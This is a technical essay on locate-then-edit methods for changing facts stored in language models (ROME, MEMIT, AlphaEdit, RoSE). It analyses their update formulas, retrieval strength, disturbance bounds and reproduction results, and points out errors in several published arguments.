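Experiments suggest that little is lost in some models. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact facts, editing one fact at a time in one layer. Generality was 97.9% for ROME and 97.85% for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 97.25% and 97.05% on GPT-J. The gap was wider on Llama-2 7B, with 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT. For the two GPT models, either β is well above average at the edited keys, or the models need much less than the whole residual to change their answer.

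In that comparison, ROME and MEMIT each edit one layer, and when there are few edits they generalize almost equally well in two of the three models. Meng and colleagues had found that ROME generalizes better with few edits, and thought its exact constraint was the likely reason. But their MEMIT edited several layers and their ROME only one.

The effect of λ agrees with the formula. A larger λ means a smaller β, so the edit should become weaker and do less damage. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, locality rose steadily while success and generality fell. Their combined score was best at a λ of about 10,000.

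Exact insertion is possible for a batch too. Gupta and colleagues derive the corresponding update, which they call EMMET:

ΔW = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

The closed-form update requires the edited keys to be linearly independent, so in GPT-2 XL it can't insert arbitrary values at more than 6,400 keys. The researchers also found that the matrix in the brackets was often close to singular, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable. With this change, the insertion is no longer exact.

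### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first uses gradient descent to find a vector z such that the model gives the new answer if the token's running vector equals z after layer 8. At layer 3, it inserts a sixth of the gap between z and the current running vector after layer 8. It then recomputes the model's internal vectors and inserts a fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, a quarter at layer 5, and so on, until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

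The algorithm measures the gap again at every step, so later layers make up some of what earlier ones failed to deliver. Suppose that β = 1 in every layer, so that each delivers half of its share, and that every contribution reaches layer 8 unchanged. The six layers then multiply the gap by 11/12, 9/10, 7/8, 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 in turn, which leaves 23% of it. Together they deliver 77% of the change, compared with 50% for a single layer.

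Later layers transform each edited layer's contribution before it reaches the last edited layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 200 CounterFact facts in three models in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. They replaced one layer's output with the value that MEMIT tries to store there, which removes any error from the closed-form step, and recorded how much the probability of the new answer rose. It rose by nearly 1 with the last layer's value, by less than 0.7 with any other layer's, and by less than 0.1 with the first layer's. When they instead optimized a value separately for each layer, the probability rose by nearly 1 at every layer.

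This test is strict for MEMIT because it tries each share alone, and a sixth of a residual need not produce the new answer by itself. But Li and colleagues also found that the farther a layer is from the last layer, the less the value MEMIT gives it resembles the one optimized for it separately. An early layer therefore seems to need more than a longer version of the same vector.

They also prove an upper bound on the error in the weights. The bound grows with the number of layers between the edited layer and the last one, partly because one step in it is loose. One term measures the difference between the full residual and a layer's share of it. That difference is never longer than the full residual, but the bound multiplies the residual's length by the number of layers. The other term measures the difference between the full residual and the one that the layer needs, which did grow with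 distance from the last layer in their measurements. Their alternative method edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a separate residual for each. In long series of edits, it improved existing methods by 35.59% on average.

Each update is optimal for its own matrix, given the keys that reach it, but no theorem covers the layers jointly. An edit at layer 3 changes the keys that ordinary text produces at layer 4 and above, while the key covariance for those layers comes from the unedited model.

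### AlphaEdit and the null space

AlphaEdit aims to leave the preserved outputs unchanged. If every row of ΔW is orthogonal to every preserved key, then ΔWK = 0, and the layer's outputs for those keys stay exactly the same. The directions orthogonal to all the preserved keys form the null space of C. Fang and colleagues prove that these directions are the same for K and KKᵀ, so an editor can find them from a d × d matrix instead of from all 100,000 keys.

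If the preserved keys span the whole space, however, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Every row of ΔW must then be zero, so no edit can leave all the preserved outputs exactly unchanged. The preserved keys normally do span the space. Gupta and colleagues point out that in practice the sample always contains d linearly independent keys, which makes C invertible.

AlphaEdit therefore uses an approximate null space. Each eigenvector of C is a direction in key space, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below a cut-off ε = 0.01. Let P be the projection onto them. Among updates confined to these directions, AlphaEdit minimizes the squared error at the edited keys plus ‖ΔW‖², with a further penalty for changing the outputs at keys edited earlier. For a single edit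 with no earlier ones, its formula reduces to

ΔW = r(Pk*)ᵀ / (1 + p), where p = ‖Pk*‖².

The layer then receives the fraction p/(1 + p) of the residual. If k* lies almost entirely in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, p is close to zero and the edit has almost no effect.

The cut-off limits the leftover disturbance. Along every direction that AlphaEdit keeps, the squared components of the preserved keys add up to at most ε, so

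‖ΔWK‖² ≤ ε‖ΔW‖² = ε‖r‖² · p/(1 + p)² ≤ ε‖r‖²/4.

The last step holds because p/(1 + p)² is at most 1/4. With ε = 0.01, the total disturbance is at most 0.0025‖r‖², so the output at any sampled key changes by at most 5% of the length of r.

This protection depends on how C is scaled. Fang and colleagues write it as a raw sum. If an implementation applies the same cut-off to the average over 100,000 keys, the bound limits only the mean squared change. The total squared change can then be as large as 250‖r‖², and the outputs for a few keys may change a great deal.

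For one edit, the three methods compare as follows.

| | Share of the residual delivered at k* | Total squared disturbance over the sample |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | ‖r‖²/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) |
| MEMIT, one layer | β/(1 + β) | ROME's, multiplied by (β/(1 + β))² |
| AlphaEdit | p/(1 + p) | At most ε‖r‖² · p/(1 + p)² |

For a single edit, AlphaEdit can't cause less total disturbance than a ROME update scaled down to the same strength. ROME's update causes the least total disturbance of any update that delivers r, so a fraction f of it causes the least of any update that delivers fr. AlphaEdit's projection can still change how the disturbance is distributed among the keys. The gains that Fang and colleagues report come from runs of 2,000 edits, in which AlphaEdit also protects the earlier edits.

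Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe ROME and AlphaEdit as opposite limits of MEMIT's objective. Infinite weight on the new pairs gives ROME, and on the preserved pairs, AlphaEdit. But their stability analysis relies on C being invertible, in which case β goes to zero and the edit vanishes as the weight on the preserved pairs grows. AlphaEdit can still make edits because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

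### The AlphaEdit reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit with its official code, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the CounterFact results, with the original figure before the reproduced one. Fluency is lower for repetitive text. Consistency measures how closely a model's text about the subject resembles a reference text about the new answer.

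| Model | Success | Generality | Locality | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% / 99.3% | 94.2% / 93.4% | 67.9% / 69.0% | 622.5 / 569.5 | 32.4 / 3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% / 99.5% | 94.0% / 94.6% | 66.4% / 66.1% | 597.9 / 547.0 | 39.4 / 2.6 |
| GPT-J | 99.8% / 99.8% | 96.4% / 96.1% | 75.5% / 75.7% | 618.5 / 522.5 | 42.1 / 15.4 |

The study reproduced the published results for success, generality and locality, but not for fluency and consistency. The unedited models also scored low on those two measures, so editing can't be the whole cause. Suresh and Hariharan suspected a function in the code that generates text for several prompts at once. Replacing it brought the consistency of the unedited models closer to the published figures, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. The study did not determine whether the edits or some other fault in the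 code caused this.

AlphaEdit doesn't preserve everything. In the confirmed figures, Llama 3 8B had a locality of 89.5% before editing and about 20 points less afterwards. CounterFact tests locality on similar subjects, and the theorem covers their keys only if the sample represents them.

Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked much better on Qwen2.5-3B than on Gemma-2 2B. On Qwen2.5-3B it reached 99.8% success and lowered locality only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2 2B it reached 45.3% success and lowered locality from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that a normalization step after Gemma-2's MLP is responsible. This step rescales the down-projection's output before the model adds it to the running vector, so the model can add a different value from the one the edit stored, even if the edit stored it perfectly.

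On Phi-3 3.8B, editing raised success only from 46.4% to 48.9%. The study suggests this may be because Phi-3 combines several projections into one matrix. But that only changes how the program stores the weights, and the down-projection still computes Wk. The unedited model was close to chance at choosing between the true and the false answer, so a fault in the code or the evaluation seems more likely to me than a failure of the algebra.

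The study also continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, success was between 48% and 49.3% in all four models tested, about what guessing between two answers would give. After 10,000, GPT-J was back at 97.8%, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether this recovery was real.

They also say ROME has no explicit way to preserve other facts, but they leave C out of its update, writing it as r k*ᵀ/(k*ᵀk*). In the original formula, C⁻¹ is there to preserve those facts.

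### Keys that an edit leaves untouched

An update of rank m has no effect on a subspace of at least d − m dimensions in key space. This follows from linear algebra and holds for any C and any way of choosing the update. ROME's update has rank one and doesn't change the output for any key q with qᵀC⁻¹k* = 0. In GPT-2 XL, these keys form a 6,399-dimensional subspace of the 6,400-dimensional key space. A batch of 100 edits has no effect on a subspace of at least 6,300 dimensions.

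If an edit changes only one layer, this guarantee extends to the model's answer. The edit changes nothing before that layer, so a prompt still produces the same keys there. If all of those keys lie in the untouched subspace, the layer's outputs stay the same, and so does everything the model computes from them.

Few real prompts will meet this condition, though. The keys that meet it form a hyperplane, and a point chosen at random almost never lies exactly on a hyperplane. Real keys will tend to have at least a small component along C⁻¹k*, which slightly changes the layer's output. No theorem here limits how strongly the later layers respond to that change.

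### Where practice departs from the assumptions

The disturbance formula describes the sampled keys. The disturbance on new text will usually be somewhat larger, because C⁻¹ is fitted to the sample. If the keys were independent and Gaussian, the mean squared disturbance would be larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n)² for n sampled keys, which is 1.14 for GPT-2 XL. Tokens from the same article are not independent, so the true factor is probably higher. Fang and colleagues describe the sample as 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, but the procedure they cite takes keys from ordinary text. The "preserved knowledge" in the theorem is therefore not guaranteed to include any particular fact.

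The theorems cover only the output of the edited matrix, so even if the edit inserts v* exactly, the model gives the new answer only if the gradient search found a suitable v*.

The assumption about k* has caused the most visible problems. ROME computes k* by averaging the key over short random texts (20 in its main experiments), so the guarantee of exact insertion may apply to a key that no actual prompt produces.

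The released code for ROME handled this inconsistently, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered. Let k₀ be the key that the prompt produces with nothing in front of it. The code used the average key k* in some places and k₀ in others:

ΔW = (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

Multiplying this by k₀ gives v* − Wk₀, so the code did insert the value exactly, at k₀. What it lost was the minimal disturbance. Compared with the best exact update at k₀, the total is larger by the factor

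(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)(k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀)².

The factor is 1 when the two keys point in the same direction, and it grows without limit as their whitened similarity approaches zero. A single edit could then ruin the model, for example by making it repeat one word over and over. Using the average key throughout eliminated the very large updates. In 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J, this correction barely changed success (99.9% before, 99.7% after), but it raised generality from 96.3% to 99.1% and locality from 75.8% to 80.6%. On GPT-2 XL, where the original code had generalized slightly better, the correction brought no such gain.

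Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and explained why it made only some edits harmful. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Adding random text before the subject moves it out of first position, so k* and k₀ differ greatly. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator of the update averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000. When the update used the average key throughout, the highest perplexity was 71.

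The correction stopped the collapse, but most edits to these facts failed. Success was 5% on GPT-2 XL, 31% on GPT-J and 19% on Llama-2 7B. The layer now returned v* at the average key, but the test prompts produced k₀. When Yang and colleagues put one of the random texts before each test prompt, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

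## How strongly a changed key retrieves the edit

A prompt seldom produces the edited key k* exactly, but the update formula also determines what the edited layer does at other keys. Multiplying ROME's ΔW by any query key q gives

ΔWq = s(q) r, where s(q) = (qᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The retrieval strength s(q) is the fraction of the residual r that the edit adds at key q. It is the whitened similarity between q and k*, divided by the whitened similarity of k* with itself, so the scale of C cancels. It equals 1 at k*. At a key with strength 0.5, the edit adds half of r, and at a key with negative strength, it moves the output away from the new value.

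For every key q, the edited layer returns exactly Wq + s(q)r. When s(q) = 1, this equals v* + W(q − k*), so even at full strength the output differs from v* by the unedited matrix's response to the change in the key.

The other methods follow the same pattern. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT adds s(q)r multiplied by β/(1 + β), the fraction of r that it adds at k*. AlphaEdit adds r multiplied by p/(1 + p) and by (qᵀPk*)/(k*ᵀPk*), with the projection P replacing C⁻¹.

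Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME's original code behaves differently because it mixes k* with the prompt's own key k₀. In that code, the edit adds s(q)/s(k₀) times the residual v* − Wk₀. If s(k₀) is 0.01, the edit is a hundred times too strong at k*. The results below hold for the published equation and the corrected code.

### The shape of an edit's reach

Retrieval strength is a linear function of the key, so doubling a key doubles its retrieval strength, and the strength for a sum of two keys is the sum of their strengths. The edit has no threshold below which it switches off.

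The keys with s(q) = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to C⁻¹k*. The keys with s(q) = 1 form a parallel hyperplane through k*. Adding a vector of any length from the first hyperplane to k* leaves the strength at 1, so some keys arbitrarily far from k* receive the full edit. The keys that receive at least half of it fill a half-space.

Distance from k* alone doesn't stop a key from retrieving the edit. But keys from real text occupy only part of the space, so this doesn't prove that any actual prompt far from k* retrieves it.

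Retrieval strength is linear in the key, and k* is an average of the subject's keys after several random texts. Since s(k*) = 1, the strengths of those keys average exactly 1. Some may be much weaker than others, but they can't all be weak. Using the key from the bare prompt instead guarantees full strength only for that prompt. Gupta and colleagues compared the two choices in 5,000 separate edits per model, using one key throughout each update. On GPT-2 XL, generality was 95.8% with the average key and 88.7% with the bare-prompt key. On GPT-J, the figures were 99.1% and 97.0%. Success on the original prompt was slightly higher with the bare-prompt key in both models.

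How much strength the model needs before it changes its answer depends on the later layers. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derive a condition for a simplified model in which the edited layer affects the answer only through one attention layer. Suppose that the old answer's score leads the new answer's by ε₁, and that the new answer should end up ahead by ε₂. Let g be the most that the full residual could raise the new answer's score relative to the old one's. The edit can then succeed at q only if

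s(q) g > ε₁ + ε₂.

For example, with ε₁ = 3, ε₂ = 2.3 and g = 10.6, a query needs more than half of the edit. A lead of 2.3 gives the new answer a probability of about 90% if only two answers compete. Because the edit adds s(q)r, the inequality must multiply r by the whitened similarity divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. The published inequality uses v* instead of r and omits the division. Lengthening the residual without changing its direction lowers the strength a query needs, but increases the change at every other key by the same factor.

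Prompts about other things need a strength close enough to zero to leave their answers unchanged. Linearity rules out some combinations of these requirements. If an unrelated key is a weighted average, with positive weights, of keys that all receive at least half of the edit, it also receives at least half. This is true of every rank-one edit, whatever matrix replaces C. With a few dozen keys in thousands of dimensions, an unrelated key is unlikely to be such an average, so some direction will usually separate the unrelated keys from those that should retrieve the edit. ROME calculates its direction from k* and C alone, without searching for one that separates these keys.

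### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the sample from ordinary text consists of 100 keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). The raw sum C then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the first direction is common and the second is rare. Let k* = (10, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.1, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1 + 1 = 2, so the retrieval strength of a query (x, y) is

s(x, y) = (0.1x + y)/2 = 0.05x + 0.5y.

The two entries of k* contribute equally to its strength, although the first is ten times as large as the second. With the identity matrix in place of C, the strength would be (10x + y)/101, which depends almost entirely on the first entry.

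| Query | Cosine with k* | Strength with C | Strength with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |

With C, the query (10, −1) receives none of the edit, although it points in nearly the same direction as k*, and the query (0, 2) receives all of it, although it is almost perpendicular to k*. Plain cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to retrieval. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the keys of reworded prompts. With the identity in place of C, the strength equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the query's length to that of k*, and the cosine is a good guide for all three queries.

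However, the identity disturbs the preserved keys in the common direction more, raising the strength at each of the 100 keys equal to (1, 0) from 0.05 to 0.099. The total squared disturbance over the sample rises from 0.50‖r‖² to 0.98‖r‖², even though the disturbance at the single rare key almost disappears. If ordinary text also produced the key (10, 0), that key would receive 99% of the edit instead of half.

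Using the identity instead of C multiplies the total disturbance by (k*ᵀCk*)(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)/‖k*‖⁴. This factor is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if k* is an eigenvector of C.

### Noise around the edited key

Now let q = k* + ξ, where ξ is noise. Its retrieval strength is

s(q) = 1 + (ξᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

If the entries of ξ are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the strength averages 1, and its variance is

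Var s = σ²‖C⁻¹k*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)² = σ²/h², where h = k*ᵀC⁻¹k* / ‖C⁻¹k*‖.

The length h is also the distance from k* to the zero hyperplane. The shortest perturbation that switches the edit off therefore has length h. It points along −C⁻¹k*, because the shortest path to a hyperplane is at right angles to it.

Random noise is far less effective. In d dimensions, noise of length h that is equally likely to point in any direction changes the strength by about 1/√d. For GPT-2 XL, with 6,400 entries per key, that is 1/80. A change in wording therefore weakens an edit substantially only if it moves the key a long way or in a direction that overlaps with C⁻¹k*.

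The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits h. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

k*ᵀC⁻¹k* ≤ ‖k*‖ · ‖C⁻¹k*‖, and therefore h ≤ ‖k*‖.

The zero hyperplane always passes through the origin, which is ‖k*‖ away from k*, so its distance h from k* is at most ‖k*‖ for any choice of C. Replacing C with the identity makes h equal to ‖k*‖. In the example, k* has length 10.05, but h is only 1.99.

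Kantorovich's inequality limits how much closer C can bring the hyperplane. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of C, then ‖k*‖/h is at most (κ + 1)/(2√κ), which is about √κ/2 when κ is large. In the example, κ is 100 and ‖k*‖/h is 5.05, the largest value the inequality allows. For AlphaEdit, the same calculation gives h = ‖Pk*‖, the length of the part of k* that lies in rarely used directions. If that part makes up a tenth of the squared length of k*, a perturbation about 32% as long as k* can switch the edit off.

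One can compute h from an edit without knowing C, because ‖ΔW‖ = ‖r‖/h. If the weight change is large relative to the residual, the zero hyperplane is close to the edited key.

Measurements from GPT-2 XL are consistent with this. ROME's code rescales C⁻¹k* to length 1, then divides by its inner product with k₀. Yang and colleagues report that this denominator averages 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for harmful ones. These values are probably the distances from the prompt's key to the zero hyperplane. If k* was about 9.6 from the hyperplane in both groups, s(k₀) was around 0.004 in the harmful cases, so the bare prompt received only about 0.4% of the corrected edit.

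An editor can also choose a compromise between C and the identity. Write the strength as s(q) = aᵀq, for a vector a with aᵀk* = 1. The total disturbance is ‖r‖²aᵀCa, and the variance under isotropic noise is σ²‖a‖². Minimizing aᵀCa + μ‖a‖² gives ROME's formula with C + μI instead of C, where I is the identity and μ sets how much weight robustness gets. In the example, the results are:

| Matrix in the formula | Strength at (10, 0) | Strength at (10, −1) | Strength at (0, 2) | Distance h | Total squared disturbance |
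|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 0.50‖r‖² |
| C + I | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.92 | 0.55‖r‖² |
| C + 10I | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 7.78 | 0.83‖r‖² |
| I | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10.05 | 0.98‖r‖² |

The first step is cheap, since h grows by 47% while the disturbance grows by 11%.

These comparisons assume isotropic noise. If the noise has covariance Σ, the variance of the strength is aᵀΣa. When Σ is proportional to C, so that the noise varies most in the directions ordinary text uses most, ROME's formula gives the smallest possible variance, and replacing C with the identity cannot reduce it. Whether C makes an edit fragile therefore depends on how prompts actually move the key.

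### The Covariance Trap study

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that C does make edits fragile. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. When the relation comes after the subject, these facts share a key, so a single value has to produce all the new answers. MEMIT-Merge finds such a value by optimizing it for all the facts together. The edited models usually gave the new answers when prompted with the statements used for editing, but less reliably when prompted with questions or instructions.

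To explain this, the researchers measured two lengths. The activation deviation D is the change in the edit's output when the key moves from the original prompt's k₀ to another prompt's q:

D = ‖ΔW(q − k₀)‖.

The tolerance radius R is the length of random noise that can be added to v* before the model stops reliably giving the new answer. It is estimated by adding noise in random directions, with ten trials at each length, and increasing the length step by step. The hypothesis is that an edit carries over to a new prompt only if D is no larger than R.

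The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 samples from S2RKE, a test set for editing several facts about one subject. The keys that a subject produced in statements, questions and instructions had average cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. Even so, D averaged 26.1, compared with an R of 23.3 for the joint edits. Replacing C with the identity cut D to 17.4. For edits of a single fact, R was 92.9, which they give as the reason earlier work on isolated edits had not reported the problem.

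On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R fell from 10.2 for isolated edits to 1.7 for joint edits. Replacing C with the identity lowered D from 2.6 to 2.2, but the deviation was still outside the tolerance.

The measurements clearly show that R falls, but Liu and colleagues' explanation for the fall is weak. They attribute it to gradients, because the directions in which different facts pull the value are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08 on Qwen. Orthogonal gradients don't oppose each other, since to a first approximation a small step that helps one fact leaves the other unchanged.

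Comparing D with R is also of limited use, mainly because they involve deviations in different directions. With one key and one value, ΔW(q − k₀) always lies along r, and it points back towards the old output when the new key retrieves less of the edit. The noise used to measure R points in random directions. In about 3,600 dimensions, random noise of length 23.3 typically moves the output only about 0.4 along r, so a deviation of the same length directly along r could do much more harm. D also leaves out W(q − k₀), the unedited matrix's response to the change in key, which also moves the layer's output away from v*.

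The study calls the failure deterministic, but it compares averages. On Qwen, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 75.5% of the instruction prompts even though D was larger than R on average.

### Does C amplify changes in the key?

The paper supports its measurements with an inequality. Let δ = q − k₀, and let K here hold the edited keys and R their residuals (in this formula R is a matrix, not the tolerance radius). MEMIT's update gives

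D = ‖RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹δ‖.

Liu and colleagues assume that KᵀC⁻¹δ ≈ 0, reasoning that changes in wording are unrelated to the meaning of the fact. Under this assumption (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹δ is approximately C⁻¹δ. They then write

D ≈ ‖C⁻¹δ‖ ≥ λ_max(C⁻¹)‖δ_proj‖ > ‖δ‖,

where λ_max(C⁻¹) is the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹ and δ_proj is the part of δ along the matching eigenvector.

The first step drops the factor RKᵀ. Restoring it makes D approximately ‖RKᵀC⁻¹δ‖, which is close to zero when KᵀC⁻¹δ is. So the assumption that produces the bound also implies that the edit barely responds to the change in wording. The last step requires the part of δ along C's rarest direction to be longer than ‖δ‖ times C's smallest eigenvalue. Whether that holds depends on the scale of C. Even if it did, the bound wouldn't follow, because ‖δ‖ is a length in key space and D is a length in value space.

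For a single edited key, where k* and k₀ are the same, no approximation is necessary:

D = ‖r‖ · |k*ᵀC⁻¹δ| / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

For the same residual, using C therefore gives a larger deviation than using the identity exactly when

|k*ᵀC⁻¹δ| / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) > |k*ᵀδ| / (1 + ‖k*‖²).

This is true only for some changes in the key. Compared with the identity, C makes an edit more sensitive to changes in rare directions and less sensitive to changes in common ones. In the two-dimensional example with exact insertion, changing the key from (10, 1) to (10, 0) removes half the edit with C and 1% with the identity. Changing it from (10, 1) to (5, 1) removes 25% with C and nearly 50% with the identity.

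A weaker version of the claim holds. For exact edits and isotropic noise, the strength is at least as variable with C as with the identity, by Cauchy–Schwarz. But the amplification is at most about √κ/2, not λ_max(C⁻¹). In measurements, D was only 1.5 times as large with C as with the identity on Qwen, and 1.2 times on Llama.

For a rough estimate of retrieval strength, suppose that a subject's keys have the same length in all prompt forms and a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and that both versions of the edit deliver nearly all of the residual. With the identity, the new prompt then has a strength of 0.9. The deviation of 17.4 is a tenth of the residual's length, which must be about 174. With C, the deviation of 26.1 is 15% of that length, so the strength is about 0.85. If these assumptions are roughly right, C weakens a typical retrieval only slightly, and the failures come mainly from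 the joint value's low tolerance for error or from individual prompts that are much worse than average.

### RoSE, and whether C is redundant

The study's proposed method, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), is designed to change both lengths. To reduce D, it replaces C with the identity, which gives ΔW = RKᵀ(I + KKᵀ)⁻¹. To increase R, it changes the gradient search for the value by averaging each fact's gradients over eight wordings, including different sentence forms, and then combining these averages across the subject's facts. The table gives the results on S2RKE when the test prompts were instructions.

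| Model | Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| | RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 22.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| | RoSE | 87.3% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Removing either part of RoSE lowered success and generality, but both reduced versions still did better than MEMIT-Merge. Training the value on several sentence forms therefore helps even when the formula keeps C instead of the identity matrix.

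Locality hardly changed, and Liu and colleagues argue that this is because C is redundant. They found an average cosine between the keys of different subjects of 0.04 on Qwen and about 0.11 on Llama. With the identity in place of C, a key's strength is its cosine with k* times the ratio of its length to that of k*. An unrelated subject's key of the same length as k* would receive about 4% of the edit on Qwen, which Liu and colleagues treat as zero.

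Small overlaps add up, however. If 100,000 keys of equal length each have a cosine of 0.04 with k*, the total squared disturbance is 100,000 × 0.0016‖r‖² = 160‖r‖², about ten times the 15.6‖r‖² calculated earlier for a typical ROME edit in GPT-2 XL. The cosines also describe only the keys of subjects, whereas Meng and colleagues estimated C from all kinds of tokens.

The redundancy argument also conflicts with the claim that C amplifies changes. If k* were orthogonal to every preserved key, Ck* would be zero. After adding a small multiple of the identity to make C invertible, k* would be an eigenvector of the resulting matrix. C⁻¹k* would then point in the same direction as k*, and the retrieval strengths would be the same with C as with the identity. C can therefore distort retrieval only if k* overlaps with the preserved keys.

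The locality scores show that an editor can drop C with little harm to unrelated facts when changing a few facts about one subject. Liu and colleagues also tested similar subjects and found cosines of about 0.5 between the keys of pairs such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". When they edited a model to output that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also output that he released the iPhone 11. This happened under both RoSE and MEMIT-Merge, which keeps C. Keeping C doesn't rule out this failure because the guarantee applies only to the total disturbance.

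## Why rewordings miss an edit and unrelated text triggers it

The wording of a prompt determines the keys at the edited layer, and so how much of the edit each key retrieves. Words after the subject can't change the key at the subject's last token, but text before the subject can, and so can another form of the name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia".

### Words after the subject

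If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the edited layer adds the same vector at "le", the last token of the name, for "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in". The same holds for methods that edit several layers, because an edit in one layer changes the next layer's key in the same way for both prompts. If the model completes only one of the prompts with "Paris", the difference must come from the later layers or from the keys of the tokens after the name.

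The prompt "The Space Needle was built in" also receives the whole edit. Only the choice of value can limit the edit to the location. The new vector must lead the model to answer "Paris" when the words after "Space Needle" call for a city, without changing the answer when they call for a year.

The usual search for the value often fails to achieve this. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) made single edits from EVOKE, a test set for detecting edits that apply too widely. They then asked the model for a different fact about the same subject, and for the same kind of fact about a different subject. The table shows how often the model gave the edited answer a higher probability than the right one.

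| Model | Same subject, unedited | Same subject, ROME | Same subject, MEMIT | Other subject, unedited | Other subject, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 50.9% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 67.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

An edit does most of its damage to prompts that share its key. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects, so a good locality score on CounterFact gives almost no information about this damage.

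Part of the problem comes from the learning rate. ROME and MEMIT search for the new vector with a rate of 0.5, and Ye and colleagues found that this pushes the vector far outside the range of the model's normal vectors, even after the code scales it back. On Llama, lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the normal range. This change alone did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds constraints meant to stop edits from applying too widely.

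### Several edits to one subject

If two facts about a subject share a key, a linear memory can't store a separate value for each. The result depends on the editing method.

With ROME, let a = C⁻¹k*/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so that aᵀk* = 1. The first edit adds (v₁ − Wk*)aᵀ, after which the matrix returns v₁ at k*. The second edit therefore adds (v₂ − v₁)aᵀ, and the two together come to

(v₁ − Wk*)aᵀ + (v₂ − v₁)aᵀ = (v₂ − Wk*)aᵀ.

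This is the update that a single edit to v₂ would have made. The first edit can therefore affect the final matrix only through its influence on v₂. It may have some influence, because the search for v₂ starts from the layer's current output, which is v₁.

When MEMIT inserts two facts with the same key k* in one batch, it changes the output at k* by (r₁ + r₂) · β/(1 + 2β). For large β, this is close to the average of the two residuals r₁ and r₂. EMMET requires exact insertion, so it has no solution if the two facts have different values. MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by using one joint value for both facts.

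Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built the S2RKE test set to measure this in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. It has 22,064 records for 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They compared edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored much lower when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods that don't use this kind of key showed little difference, but they edited less well in general.

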